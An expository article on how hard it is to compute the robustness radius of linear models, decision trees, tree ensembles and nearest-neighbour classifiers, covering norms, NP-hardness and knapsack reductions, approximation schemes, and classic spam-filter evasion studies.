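# How hard it is to compute the robustness radius of linear models, tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers

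## The robustness radius and the senses in which it can be hard to compute

The robustness radius of a classifier at an input is the size of the smallest change to that input that alters the classifier's prediction. If a spammer can get a blocked message past a filter by swapping two words, the filter's radius at that message is at most two words. People who run classifiers against opponents want the radius to be large. A rejected loan applicant can also use the nearest input with the other label to see what would have had to be different. Researchers have studied the same quantity, up to the choice of distance, under several names. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2016), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, write of the "optimal evasion problem". Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, look for the minimal adversarial perturbation,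 and Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, look for the closest counterfactual explanation.

### Definition and norms

Let f be a classifier that assigns a label to every vector x of d numerical features. The robustness radius at x is

r* = min ‖δ‖ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ f(x),

where the perturbation δ is a vector of changes, one per feature, and ‖δ‖ is its norm, the rule for measuring its size. If no input anywhere receives another label, r* is infinite.

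Four norms are commonly used. For a classifier with three features, one possible perturbation is δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4), which raises the first feature, leaves the second unchanged and lowers the third.

| Norm | What it measures | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| ℓ1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7 |
| ℓ2 | Euclidean length | √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5 |
| ℓ∞ | largest single change | 0.4 |

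Which perturbation is smallest depends on the norm. Suppose that δ′ = (0, 0.6, 0) also flips the label. It changes one feature and has length 0.6 under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. This makes it smaller than δ under ℓ0 and ℓ1 but larger under ℓ2 and ℓ∞. According to Kantchelian and colleagues, ℓ0 generally favours changes to a few features by any amount, while ℓ∞ favours small changes spread evenly over all of them. The norms differ less when features take only the values 0 and 1. In that case ℓ1 equals ℓ0, ℓ2 ranks perturbations in the same order, and ℓ∞ is 1 for every change. Barceló and colleagues give an example with black-and-white images of handwritten digits. The nearest counterfactual to one image of a 4 differs from it in 13 of 784 pixels and is classified as a 9, so the ℓ0 radius at that image is 13.

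### Deciding, computing, and asking whether any answer exists

The definition gives rise to three computational problems. The decision problem is to determine whether some input within a fixed budget ε of x receives a different label from x. The computation problem is to find r*, and usually the input that attains it. The feasibility problem is to determine whether any input, at any distance, receives a different label from x.

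Binary search can approximate r* to any desired precision by solving the decision problem repeatedly. The search starts with a radius R at which the answer is yes, so r* lies between 0 and R. Each step solves the decision problem at the midpoint of the current interval. If the answer is yes, r* lies in the lower half; otherwise it lies in the upper half, and the search continues in the half that contains r*. After t steps the interval has width R/2^t, so with R = 1, twenty steps determine r* to within a millionth. Conversely, anyone who has r* can answer the decision problem by comparing it with ε. Chen and colleagues therefore treat the two problems as equally hard.

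The feasibility question is never harder than computing the radius, because an algorithm for r* has to report whether r* is finite. If feasibility is hard to decide, the radius is therefore hard to compute under every norm, since feasibility doesn't depend on the norm. However, an easy feasibility question does not make the radius easy to compute. In a nearest-neighbour classifier, a single training point of the other class shows that r* is finite but gives little information about how close the boundary is to x.

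Most practical work bounds r* from above and below without computing it exactly. An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the label. Every such perturbation δ proves that r* ≤ ‖δ‖, so a successful attack gives an upper bound. A failed attack proves nothing, since a better one might have succeeded. A verifier gives a certified lower bound by proving that no input within some distance of x has another label. An exact verifier solves the decision problem for every ε. A relaxed verifier is faster but may return "unknown", so binary search with it gives a valid lower bound that may be smaller than r*. If an attack succeeds at 0.30 and a verifier certifies 0.12, r* lies between the two, and the certified bound is too low by a factor of at most 2.5.

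### The classifiers

A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b, where the vector w holds one weight per feature and b is a constant. It predicts one class when the score is positive and the other when it is negative, so the boundary between the classes is a flat surface, called a hyperplane. Logistic regression and linear support vector machines are both linear classifiers. They set the weights differently during training, but once the weights are fixed, the training method does not affect the radius.

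A decision tree sends an input x from the root node down to a leaf, which holds the prediction. Each node before the leaf compares one feature with a threshold, and x goes left if the feature is at most the threshold and right otherwise. The inputs that reach a leaf form its box, a possibly unbounded region with sides parallel to the axes. For example, if the root tests x₁ ≤ 0.5 and its right-hand child tests x₂ ≤ 2, then the leaf reached by going right and then left has the box x₁ > 0.5 and x₂ ≤ 2. A tree with a single test is a stump. Some trees have tests that combine several features, but Kantchelian and colleagues note that ensembles seldom use them. A tree ensemble adds up the outputs of several trees. With two classes, the prediction is the sign of the summed leaf values. This format covers both boosted trees and random forests, and a majority vote is the special case in which every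 leaf holds +1 or −1.

One can answer the feasibility question for a single tree by looking through its leaves for the other label, but for a sum of trees one must also work out which leaves the same input can reach. For example, suppose two stumps split on the same feature. The first outputs +1 if x₁ > 0.5 and −3 otherwise; the second outputs +1 if x₁ ≤ 0.5 and −3 otherwise. Each has a positive leaf, but no input reaches both, so the sum is −2 everywhere and the ensemble never predicts the positive class.

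The k-nearest-neighbour classifier stores its training points and fits no other parameters. To label x, it finds the k training points closest to x and takes the majority label among them, with k odd so that the vote cannot tie. Barceló and colleagues describe this as growing a ball around x until it contains (k+1)/2 points of one class, which becomes the label. If both classes reach that count at the same radius, they choose the positive class. With k = 1, each training point determines the label throughout its Voronoi cell, the set of inputs nearer to it than to any other training point. Barceló and colleagues use the same distance to find neighbours and to measure the perturbation, so changing the norm changes both the classifier and how the perturbation is measured.

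Because of the tie rule, there may be no smallest perturbation that flips the label. Suppose k = 1, x = 0, and the training set has a positive point at 0 on the number line and a negative one at 2. The midpoint 1 is a tie and so is classified as positive, while every point beyond it is negative. Perturbations slightly longer than 1 can therefore flip the label, but a perturbation of exactly 1 does not. In such cases r* is the greatest lower bound of the distances that flip the label, which here is 1. Trees behave the same way at their thresholds. This affects the decision problem only when ε equals r* exactly, but proofs have to account for it.

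### Polynomial time, NP-completeness and reductions

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it takes is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. For example, checking a guest list for duplicates by comparing every pair of names takes n(n−1)/2 comparisons for n names, or 4,950 for a hundred. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* describes polynomial time as the accepted standard for feasibility and exponential time as the traditional sign of intractability. At n = 100, n² is 10,000, while 2ⁿ is about 10³⁰. The criterion is rough, since n²⁰ is also polynomial, but it has held up as a first way to sort problems by difficulty.

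For many problems, nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm, although anyone can check a proposed solution quickly. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* gives the example of choosing one hundred of four hundred students for dormitory places, given the Dean's list of pairs who must not both get in. Checking a selection means comparing its 4,950 pairs with the list, but there are more possible selections to try than atoms in the known universe. NP is the class of decision problems whose yes answers have proofs that can be checked in polynomial time. A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP translates into it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give one for every problem in NP, which is what "P = NP" means. Most theorists think this is false, but nobody has proved it either way. Kantchelian and colleagues explain that the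 feasibility question for tree ensembles is in NP because an input with the other label serves as the proof, and running the model on it takes time proportional to the model's size.

We prove such hardness with a reduction, a polynomial-time translation of one problem into another that preserves yes and no answers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reduction from 3-SAT to the dormitory problem. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding, for a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r", whether some truth values make at least one of the three conditions in every clause true. For each clause, we create three mutually incompatible students, one per condition. We also make any two students incompatible if their conditions contradict each other, such as "r" and "not r". If there are n clauses, we look for n compatible students. Any valid selection contains exactly one student per clause and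 no contradictory pair, so it gives truth values that satisfy every clause. Conversely, truth values that satisfy every clause give a valid selection. A fast method for the dormitory problem would therefore give a fast method for 3-SAT, which is NP-complete, so the dormitory problem is NP-complete too. Similarly, to prove that a radius is hard to compute, we start from a problem already known to be hard and build a classifier out of it.

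A classifier built in this way may be unlike any that a training algorithm would produce. NP-hardness concerns the worst case, and Kantchelian and colleagues remark, right after their hardness proof, that the ensembles common learners produce might still be easy to evade in practice.

### Hardness that comes from large numbers

Some NP-hard problems are hard only because their inputs can contain very large numbers. The standard example is the knapsack problem, in which a hiker wants the most valuable selection of items whose total weight is at most W. The University of Edinburgh's *Fully Polynomial Time Approximation Schemes* (2024), a set of lecture slides, solves it with a table whose entry M[i, w] is the best value one can get from the first i items within weight w. If item i doesn't fit, M[i, w] is M[i−1, w]. If it does, M[i, w] is the larger of M[i−1, w] and the item's value plus M[i−1,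 w − wᵢ], where wᵢ is its weight. With three items of 3, 4 and 5 kg, worth 4, 5 and 6, and a limit of 7 kg, the table has 4 × 8 = 32 entries and the answer is 9, from the first two items.

If the same weights are written in micrograms, each number becomes nine digits longer and the table grows to about 28 billion entries. The running time is polynomial in the size of the numbers but exponential in the number of digits needed to write them. Input length is measured in digits, so the algorithm does not run in polynomial time. Such an algorithm is called pseudo-polynomial, and an NP-hard problem that has one is called weakly NP-hard. A weakly NP-hard problem may be easy to solve when its numbers are small integers. Other problems stay NP-hard even when all their numbers are small, including 3-SAT, which has no numbers.

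### Settling for an approximation

When an exact answer is too hard to compute, an estimate with a guarantee may be enough. The approximation ratio is the worst-case factor by which an algorithm's estimate can exceed the true minimum. For example, if the shortest tour of a set of addresses is 10 km, a route planner with ratio 2 never returns one longer than 20 km. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) defines the ratio for verifiers as the true minimum r* divided by the certified lower bound r. The two definitions agree, because if a verifier's bound always satisfies r ≤ r* ≤ αr, then αr is an estimate that exceeds r* by a factor of at most α.

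The best one can hope for on an NP-hard problem is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS. It reaches ratio 1 + ε for any chosen ε > 0, in time polynomial in both the input length and 1/ε. Here ε is a tolerance, not the perturbation budget. Knapsack is a maximisation problem, and its FPTAS guarantees at least 1 − ε times the optimum. The algorithm discards any item that is too heavy on its own, then rounds the values of the remaining n items down to multiples of εV/n, where V is the largest of those values. No item loses more than εV/n, so no selection loses more than εV, which is at most a fraction ε of the best total. After rounding there are at most n²/ε possible totals, so a table indexed by total value instead of weight has about n³/ε entries. For twenty items, that is 80,000 entries at a tolerance of 10% and 800,000 at 1%.

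### When the exponent grows with k

For nearest-neighbour classifiers, the difficulty depends on the number of neighbours k as well as the number of training points n, so we distinguish two kinds of running time. A running time of n^O(k) is polynomial for each fixed k, but the exponent can grow in proportion to k. A problem is fixed-parameter tractable if it has an algorithm with running time f(k)·n^c, where the factor f(k) may be huge but the exponent c does not depend on k.

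The dormitory example shows the difference. Suppose the Dean wants to reject ten of the 400 students so that no incompatible pair remains. Trying every possible set of ten would mean checking about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ sets. It is much faster to pick any incompatible pair, one of whom has to go, and try rejecting each in turn. Repeating this with the remaining students for up to ten rounds gives at most 2¹⁰ branches. The total running time is O(2^k·n²), which Marx's *Fixed Parameter Algorithms* gives for this problem under its usual name, vertex cover. With k = 10 and n = 400, that is around 160 million steps.

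If the Dean instead wants ten compatible students *admitted*, the trick fails, because finding an incompatible pair says little about whom to admit. This is the clique problem on graphs, and the obvious algorithm tries every set of k students, which takes about n^k time. Theorists classify such problems as W[1]-hard. In *Complexity theory*, Blazej compares the distinction between fixed-parameter tractable and W[1]-hard problems to that between polynomial-time and NP-hard ones. An f(k)·n^c algorithm for any W[1]-hard problem would yield one for clique, which specialists consider very unlikely. W[1]-hardness is therefore strong evidence that no such algorithm exists but, like NP-hardness, falls short of an unconditional proof.

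### The result for neural networks

Much of the interest in radii that are hard to compute comes from neural networks, especially those built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which alternate weighted sums with a step that replaces negative values by zero. For these networks the decision problem is NP-complete. Weng and colleagues prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can approximate the ℓ1 radius of a ReLU network with n neurons to within a factor of 0.99 ln n.

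This difficulty may not be specific to neural networks. The proof is a reduction, which needs only a model flexible enough to encode a combinatorial problem, so any other model with that flexibility might present the same difficulty. Tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers are a fair test because both can represent very complicated boundaries. If their radii are easy to approximate, the difficulty comes from something particular to networks. If not, expressive power is the likelier explanation, though one would still have to say which kind of expressive power, and under which norm.

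## Linear models: the radius as distance to a hyperplane

A linear classifier changes its prediction where the score w·x + b changes sign, so its robustness radius is the distance from x to the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. When we measure perturbations in the ℓp norm with p ≥ 1, that distance has a formula:

r* = |w·x + b| / ‖w‖q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The norm in the denominator usually differs from the norm of the perturbation. The denominator is the ℓ∞ norm of the weights for an ℓ1 radius, their ℓ1 norm for an ℓ∞ radius, and their ℓ2 norm for an ℓ2 radius. Evaluating the formula takes one pass over the features.

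### Proof of the formula

Let s = w·x + b be the score, and suppose that it is positive (the negative case is symmetrical). A perturbation δ changes the score by w·δ, so to reach the hyperplane it must lower the score by s. The most that a perturbation of length 1 can change the score is the dual norm of w:

‖w‖′ = max w·δ over all δ with ‖δ‖ = 1.

Mangasarian (2003), in *Support Vector Machine Classification via Parameterless Robust Linear Programming*, derives the inequality |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖′‖δ‖ from this definition. By Hölder's inequality, the dual of the ℓp norm is the ℓq norm. For example, an ℓ∞ perturbation of length 1 can move every feature by 1, which changes the score by up to the sum of the absolute weights, ‖w‖1. An ℓ1 perturbation of length 1 can move the features by a total of 1, which changes the score most when all the movement is in the feature with the largest absolute weight,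 ‖w‖∞.

Any δ that reaches the hyperplane therefore satisfies s ≤ |w·δ| ≤ ‖w‖q‖δ‖p, and so ‖δ‖p ≥ s/‖w‖q. Hence r* is at least the value in the formula. To prove that it is no larger, we need a perturbation of exactly that length that reaches the hyperplane. With w = (3, 4), b = −2 and x = (1, 1), the score is 3 + 4 − 2 = 5.

| Norm | Perturbation that attains the bound | Norm of w | δ in the example | r* |
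|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | change only the feature with the largest absolute weight | 4 | (0, −5/4) | 5/4 |
| ℓ2 | move straight against w | 5 | (−3/5, −4/5) | 1 |
| ℓ∞ | move every feature equally, each against the sign of its weight | 7 | (−5/7, −5/7) | 5/7 |

All three perturbed points lie on the hyperplane. The ℓ1 perturbation, for instance, leads to (1, −1/4), where the score is 3 − 1 − 2 = 0. A slightly longer step in the same direction flips the label.

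A single expression gives the direction to the nearest point of the hyperplane for the other norms too. According to *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022), which credits the result to Melachrinoudis (1997), the i-th component of this direction has size |wᵢ|^(q−1) and the sign that lowers the score. With q = 2 the direction is −w, and with q = 1 every component has size 1, as in the table. The ℓ1 case is the limit as q goes to infinity, where the component with the largest weight dominates the others.

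The formula does not cover the ℓ0 norm, but that case is even simpler. If features can take any real value, changing a single feature with a non-zero weight is enough to change the label, so the ℓ0 radius is 1. For the same reason, some input receives the other label unless all the weights are zero, so the feasibility question is trivial.

### Where the formula comes from

Mangasarian's *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane* (1997; journal version 1999) gave a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane under any norm. Audet, Hansen and colleagues restate it as the formula above in *Exact Solution of L∞-norm and L2-norm Plane Separation* (2004). They note that others had derived such distances in different settings, but that Mangasarian appears to have been the first to use them explicitly for linear classification.

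Mangasarian wanted to train a classifier by finding the plane that minimises the total distance of the misclassified points from it. This is much harder than measuring the distance to a given plane. One can rescale w so that its dual norm is 1, but the search is then over the surface of a ball, which is not convex. If distances are in ℓ1, the surface is that of a cube with 2d flat faces, and solving one linear program per face solves the problem. For every other p, Mangasarian shows that a related decision problem is NP-complete. In 2004, Audet and colleagues solved random instances with 20,000 points and six features exactly on 3.06 GHz Xeon machines. This took about six minutes of processor time under ℓ∞ and 1.6 hours under ℓ2.

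The formula also shows how some training methods affect the radius through the weights they produce. Support vector machines are trained to have a wide gap between two parallel planes on which the score is +1 and −1. In ℓp the gap has width 2/‖w‖q, so a point on either plane has radius 1/‖w‖q. As Mangasarian points out, penalising ‖w‖1 during training in effect widens the ℓ∞ gap.

### Several classes

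With more than two classes, a linear classifier has a weight vector wₖ and a constant bₖ for each class k and predicts the class with the highest score. If x has label c, another class j overtakes c on the far side of the hyperplane where their scores are equal. The radius is the distance to the nearest such hyperplane:

r* = min over j ≠ c of (score of c − score of j) / ‖w_c − w_j‖q.

A third class may have the highest score where j overtakes c, but the label is no longer c either way. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, compute the minimal change by solving the problem for each other class and keeping the smallest answer. Checking only the runner-up isn't enough, because a class with a lower score can be nearer. If c leads the runner-up by 2 points with weight difference (1, 0), and another class by 5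 points with weight difference (3, 4), their ℓ2 distances are 2 and 1.

### Features confined to a range

Pixels have a minimum and a maximum brightness, and word counts can't be negative. If each feature i must stay between lᵢ and uᵢ, the nearest point of the hyperplane may lie outside the permitted box. In the example, suppose both features must lie in [0, 1]. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ perturbations lead to (0.4, 0.2) and (2/7, 2/7), which are allowed, but the ℓ1 perturbation leads to (1, −1/4), which isn't. Clipping the second feature to 0 leaves the original label unchanged, because the score at (1, 0) is 1.

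Computing the radius now means minimising ‖δ‖p subject to w·(x + δ) + b = 0 and the limits on each feature, instead of evaluating a formula. This problem is a linear program for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and a convex quadratic program for ℓ2, so general-purpose solvers can solve it in polynomial time. Hein and Andriushchenko prove that sorting the features is enough to solve it in O(d log d) time for all three norms.

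For ℓ1, we go through the features from largest to smallest absolute weight and move each as far as its limit allows, stopping when the score reaches zero. In the example, lowering the second feature from 1 to 0 reduces the score by 4, and lowering the first by 1/3 removes the remaining 1. The radius rises from 5/4 to 4/3. For ℓ∞, we move all features by a common amount t, stopping each one at its limit. The drop in the score is a piecewise linear function of t whose slope changes only where a feature stops. We sort those points, find the segment on which the drop equals s, and solve one linear equation. The ℓ2 case works in the same way, except that feature i moves by t|wᵢ|.

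Limits on the features can also make the radius infinite. If the score stays above zero even when every feature is moved to the limit that lowers it most, no permitted input has the other label. In that case, the attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019), which solves this problem repeatedly, moves to the corner of the box closest to the hyperplane. The radius is also easy to compute under these limits when distance is the number of changed features. We compute how far each feature alone could lower the score, then count how many of the largest amounts it takes to reach a total of s.

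*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) considers perturbations that must leave a second linear score w⋆·x unchanged, for example because that score determines the true label. The paper's lemma implies that the radius formula still holds under this restriction if ‖w‖q is replaced by the smallest value of ‖w − κw⋆‖q over all numbers κ. With w⋆ = (1, 1) in the example, the minimum is at κ = 3.5, so the norm falls from 5 to about 0.71 and the ℓ2 radius grows from 1 to about 7.1.

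### Yes/no features

Everything so far assumes the attacker can change a feature by any amount. A spam filter often records only whether a word is present, so the attacker can only flip a feature. Let gᵢ be the amount by which flipping feature i lowers the score. The label changes when the gᵢ of the flipped features add up to more than s.

If every flip counts equally toward the distance, flipping the features with the largest gains first is optimal. No set of k flips can lower the score by more than the sum of the k largest gains, so if those flips are not enough, no other k flips are. With a score of 5 and gains of 3, 2.5 and 1, one flip is not enough, but the two largest gains add up to 5.5, so the ℓ0 radius is 2. Sorting again dominates the running time.

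When costs are unequal, a greedy attacker can miss the lowest-cost set of flips. Suppose that the score must fall by at least 10 and that three features are available: A has gain 7 and cost 5, while B and C each have gain 5 and cost 4. A has both the largest gain and the best ratio of gain to cost, so a greedy attacker flips A and then B, at a total cost of 9. Flipping B and C also lowers the score by 10, at a total cost of 8.

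Choosing which features to flip is a knapsack problem. The items to pack are the features left unchanged. Each feature's weight is its gain, and its value is the cost saved by not flipping it. The gains sum to 17 and the flipped features must account for at least 10, so the knapsack holds at most 7. The best selection is A, which saves 5 of the total cost of 13 and leaves B and C to be flipped.

The translation also works in the other direction, which proves NP-hardness. Given a knapsack problem with whole-number weights and limit W, we can build a linear classifier whose feature weights are the item weights and which predicts the positive class when the features present weigh more than W in total. The original input has every feature present, and removing a feature adds the item's value to the distance. The smallest change that flips the label then leaves the most valuable selection that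 fits. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) uses nearly the same classifier to show that certain explanations are hard to compute because they require counting all the selections that fit.

Flipping different features can also move the input by different distances without anyone assigning weights. If feature i can take only the values 0 and aᵢ, flipping it moves the input by a distance of aᵢ under the ordinary ℓ1 norm. Sums of decision stumps lead to another version of the knapsack problem.

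### Solving the knapsack version

Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) studied this problem in *Adversarial Classification*, an early paper on spammers who adapt to a filter. Their filter was naive Bayes, which sums one log-odds term per feature and is therefore linear when the features are yes/no. They assumed the spammer knows all the filter's parameters and wants the minimum-cost change that gets a message through. They wrote the task as an integer linear program, noted that it is NP-hard because the knapsack problem reduces to it, and solved it by dynamic programming.

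The table is like the hiker's, except that M[i, t] is now the lowest cost of reducing the score by at least t using only the first i features. It is the smaller of M[i−1, t] and the cost of flipping feature i plus M[i−1, t − gᵢ]. If the gains are whole numbers and the score must drop by T, the table has about d·T entries, or 30 in the example. This algorithm is pseudo-polynomial, so the problem is only weakly NP-hard. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) gives a similar algorithm even for counting the inputs that a linear model with small whole-number weights accepts.

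Real log-odds are not whole numbers, so Dalvi and colleagues round them and note that finer rounding gives any desired precision. This precision is in the score and does not by itself give an approximation ratio for r*, because a tiny error in the gains can exclude the lowest-cost set. If rounding reduced the combined gain of B and C from 10 to 9.99, the algorithm would return A and B instead, and in other examples the difference in cost could be far larger.

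To get a guaranteed ratio, we keep the gains exact and round the costs, much as the FPTAS for knapsack rounds the values. The rounding error must be small compared with r*, which may be far below the largest cost. We therefore try each of the at most d possible values of C, the highest cost of any flip in the optimal solution. For each value, we discard all features that cost more than C and round the remaining costs up to multiples of εC/d. We then keep the result with the lowest total cost. For the correct C, the total error is at most εC, and therefore at most εr*, because r* is at least C. This takes about d⁴/ε table entries, or 1.6 million for twenty features and a tolerance of 10%. Although the exact radius is NP-hard to compute, we can approximate it as closely as we like.

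The continuous formula still gives a certified lower bound. Each unit of cost lowers the score by at most the best gain-to-cost ratio of any single flip, so r* is at least the required drop divided by that ratio. In the example, the bound is 10/1.4, or about 7.1, and the true value is 8. Dalvi and colleagues use the same bound to skip any message that would cost the spammer more to disguise than the message is worth.

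Their experiments tested both kinds of cost on 481 spam and 2,412 legitimate messages. The unaltered filter missed 94 spam messages at its most aggressive setting. When the spammer could add up to 20 words at equal cost, the filter missed all 481. When each word's cost was proportional to its length, with a limit of 200 characters, it missed 477. On 2004 hardware, the greedy algorithm for equal costs took less than 5 milliseconds per message and the length-based version took around 500. That is manageable for an NP-hard problem, but messages furthest from the boundary took longer.

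### Attackers who do not know the weights

Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, objected that spammers rarely know a filter's weights. Their attacker starts with one blocked message and one that gets through, and can only submit messages and see which are blocked. Part of the difficulty is then learning about the classifier, and they measure the difficulty by the number of queries.

For continuous features, this attacker does almost as well as one who knows everything, coming within a factor of 1 + ε of the optimum. The attacker first changes the blocked message into the permitted one, one feature at a time, to find a feature that affects the label. A binary search on that feature finds a point near the hyperplane, and searching along each of the other features from there gives their relative weights. The attacker then changes only the feature with the highest ratio of weight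 to cost, which is the ℓ1 solution with costs included.

For yes/no features, Lowd and Meek prove that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given feature can ever affect the label. If the other features have whole-number weights and this one has a weight between 0 and 1, it matters only if some of the other weights add up exactly to the threshold, which is the subset-sum problem. However, this result is about learning the classifier. Anyone who has the weights can compute the radius by sorting when all feature changes count equally.

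Even without knowing the weights, the attacker can find a message with at most twice the minimum number of changes, when all changes count equally. The algorithm starts from the permitted message and undoes any change from the original spam that isn't needed. It then tries to replace two changes with one new one, and repeats both steps until neither helps. If the result had more than twice as many changes as the optimum, some change in the optimum would lower the spam score by more than two of the changes in the result combined, so the algorithm would not have stopped.

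Lowd and Meek tested this on two linear filters with almost 290,000 yes/no features, which they trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They computed the true optimum greedily from the weights. The attacker's cost was 11% to 17% above this optimum in the median run, depending on the filter and the word list, and never more than 50% above it. These figures exclude the 16% of runs on one filter and 28% on the other in which the attacker never found a first word that mattered. With a 23,000-word dictionary, the median attack on the naive Bayes filter changed 23 words and took about 261,000 queries.

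## Single trees and Euclidean 1-nearest-neighbour: a minimum over convex regions

The radius of a linear classifier is easy to compute because the inputs with a different label fill a half-space (everything on one side of a hyperplane), or a few half-spaces if there are several classes. Decision trees and nearest-neighbour classifiers have much more irregular boundaries, but the inputs with a different label still divide into convex regions, which contain the whole straight segment between any two of their points. Finding the nearest point of a convex region is a standard optimisation problem, so we can solve it for each region and keep the smallest distance.

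### The principle

Suppose that the inputs with a different label from x are the union of s non-empty regions P₁, …, P_s, and that at most m linear inequalities describe each region. Then

r* = min over i of ( min ‖z − x‖ over all z in Pᵢ ).

The inner minimisation is a quadratic program under ℓ2 and a linear program under ℓ1 and ℓ∞, as it is for linear models with limits on their features. For ℓ∞, we add a variable t and minimise it subject to the region's inequalities and −t ≤ zⱼ − xⱼ ≤ t for every feature j. This program has d + 1 variables and at most m + 2d inequalities. For ℓ1, we give each feature its own t and minimise their sum. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2019) prove in *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* that the running time of the whole search is s times a polynomial in m and d under all three norms.

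The solver can include any part of its boundary that a region leaves out, since r* is the greatest lower bound of the distances at which the label flips. The regions may overlap, as long as together they cover exactly the inputs with the other label. Someone who wants one particular label, such as "approved", needs to search only the regions with that label.

The multi-class linear classifier is the case with one region for every other class and one inequality per region. The inner problems are easy, and Yang and colleagues found that the number of regions, s, dominates the running time. A large s makes this method slow, but it doesn't prove that the radius is hard to compute, because another algorithm might avoid visiting every region.

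### The boxes of a decision tree

In a single tree, the regions are the boxes of the leaves that hold another label. Chen and colleagues compute the boxes from the root down, starting with the whole space. If a node tests whether feature t is at most η, its left child inherits the box with the upper limit on feature t lowered to η, and its right child inherits the box with the lower limit raised to η. A limit that is already tighter stays as it is. If a feature's lower limit reaches its upper limit, the box is empty and the algorithm ignores that branch.

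Finding the nearest point of a box does not require a solver. If the box confines feature t to the interval from l to r, the smallest change to that feature is

- 0 if xₜ is already in the interval,
- a decrease of xₜ − r if xₜ is above it,
- an increase of l − xₜ if xₜ is below it.

The limits on each feature do not depend on the values of the others, so changing each feature as little as possible minimises the perturbation under every norm.

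In an example tree, the root tests x₁ ≤ 5, its left child tests x₂ ≤ 7 and its right child tests x₂ ≤ 2, which gives four leaves. The input (3, 4) reaches leaf A.

| Leaf | Box | Label | Change needed | ℓ0 | ℓ1 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | x₁ ≤ 5, x₂ ≤ 7 | + | none | – | – | – | – |
| B | x₁ ≤ 5, x₂ > 7 | − | (0, 3) | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | x₁ > 5, x₂ ≤ 2 | − | (2, −2) | 2 | 4 | 2.83 | 2 |
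| D | x₁ > 5, x₂ > 2 | + | (2, 0) | – | – | – | – |

Leaves A and D have the same label as the input, so only B and C count. B is nearer under ℓ0 and ℓ1, with radii of 1 and 3. C is nearer under ℓ2 and ℓ∞, with radii of 2.83 and 2.

Writing out a box takes about d steps, so the algorithm runs in O(nd) time for a tree with n nodes. Chen and colleagues also give an O(n) version for ℓ∞, which keeps a single box and a running distance as it walks the tree. A step down to a child changes only one limit of one feature. If that limit excludes x, the running distance becomes the larger of its old value and the distance from x to the limit. When the walk returns to the parent, the algorithm restores the old limit and distance. In the example, the walk reaches B with distance 3. It then returns to the root and steps right, which makes the distance 2, and the distance is still 2 when it reaches C.

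The same idea works for ℓ1 if we also store how much each feature currently contributes to the distance, because a path may test a feature twice. Suppose the input has x₁ = 3 and the path requires x₁ > 5 and later x₁ > 8. The first feature's contribution then rises from 2 to 5, so we have to replace the old amount instead of adding the new one to it. If the features are limited to a permitted range, the walk can start from that range instead of the whole space.

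Some trees have tests that combine several features, such as x₁ + 2x₂ ≤ 4. Their leaf regions are not boxes, so clipping each feature separately does not find the nearest point. But each region is still convex, defined by at most one inequality per level of the tree. Yang and colleagues show that solving one linear or quadratic program per leaf is enough to find the radius, so the computation still takes polynomial time.

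Single trees also avoid the knapsack problem that arises for linear models when yes/no features have unequal costs. A leaf requires certain features to be present and others to be absent. The lowest-cost way to reach it is to flip exactly the features that violate these requirements, so we don't have to search over subsets of features. We add up the costs of these flips for each leaf and take the smallest total.

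The algorithm takes linear time in the size of the tree, but the tree can be exponentially larger than a linear model that represents the same classifier. For example, a linear model can express a majority vote over d yes/no features, with d odd, using d equal weights. In a tree, a path can end only once more than half of the features are known to have the same value, so each leaf receives at most a fraction 2^(−d/2) of the possible inputs. The tree therefore needs at least 2^(d/2) leaves, which is about 10¹⁵ for a hundred features.

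Yang and colleagues trained trees of depth at most five on nine datasets and compared the exact ℓ∞ radius with the size of the perturbations found by a general-purpose black-box attack, which only queries the classifier. Averaged over 100 inputs per dataset, the attack overestimated the radius by 31% to 99%, depending on the dataset.

### The cells of a nearest-neighbour classifier

When a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier uses Euclidean distance, the inputs with another label are the union of the Voronoi cells of the other-class training points. To see that these cells are convex, take an other-class point v and a training point u of the input's own class. A point z is at least as close to v as to u if

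‖z − v‖² ≤ ‖z − u‖².

Expanding both sides and cancelling ‖z‖² leaves 2(v − u)·z ≥ ‖v‖² − ‖u‖², which is linear in z and so defines a half-space. Its boundary is the bisector of u and v, the hyperplane halfway between them and perpendicular to the line joining them. The cell of v is the intersection of n − 1 such half-spaces, one for each of the other training points.

A region described by relatively few inequalities can have a huge number of corners. Suppose one training point is at the origin of d-dimensional space and two more are on each axis, at distance 2 in either direction. The bisectors confine every coordinate of the origin's cell to between −1 and 1, so the cell is a cube with 2d faces and 2^d corners. For digit images with 784 pixels, that is 1,568 inequalities and about 10²³⁶ corners.

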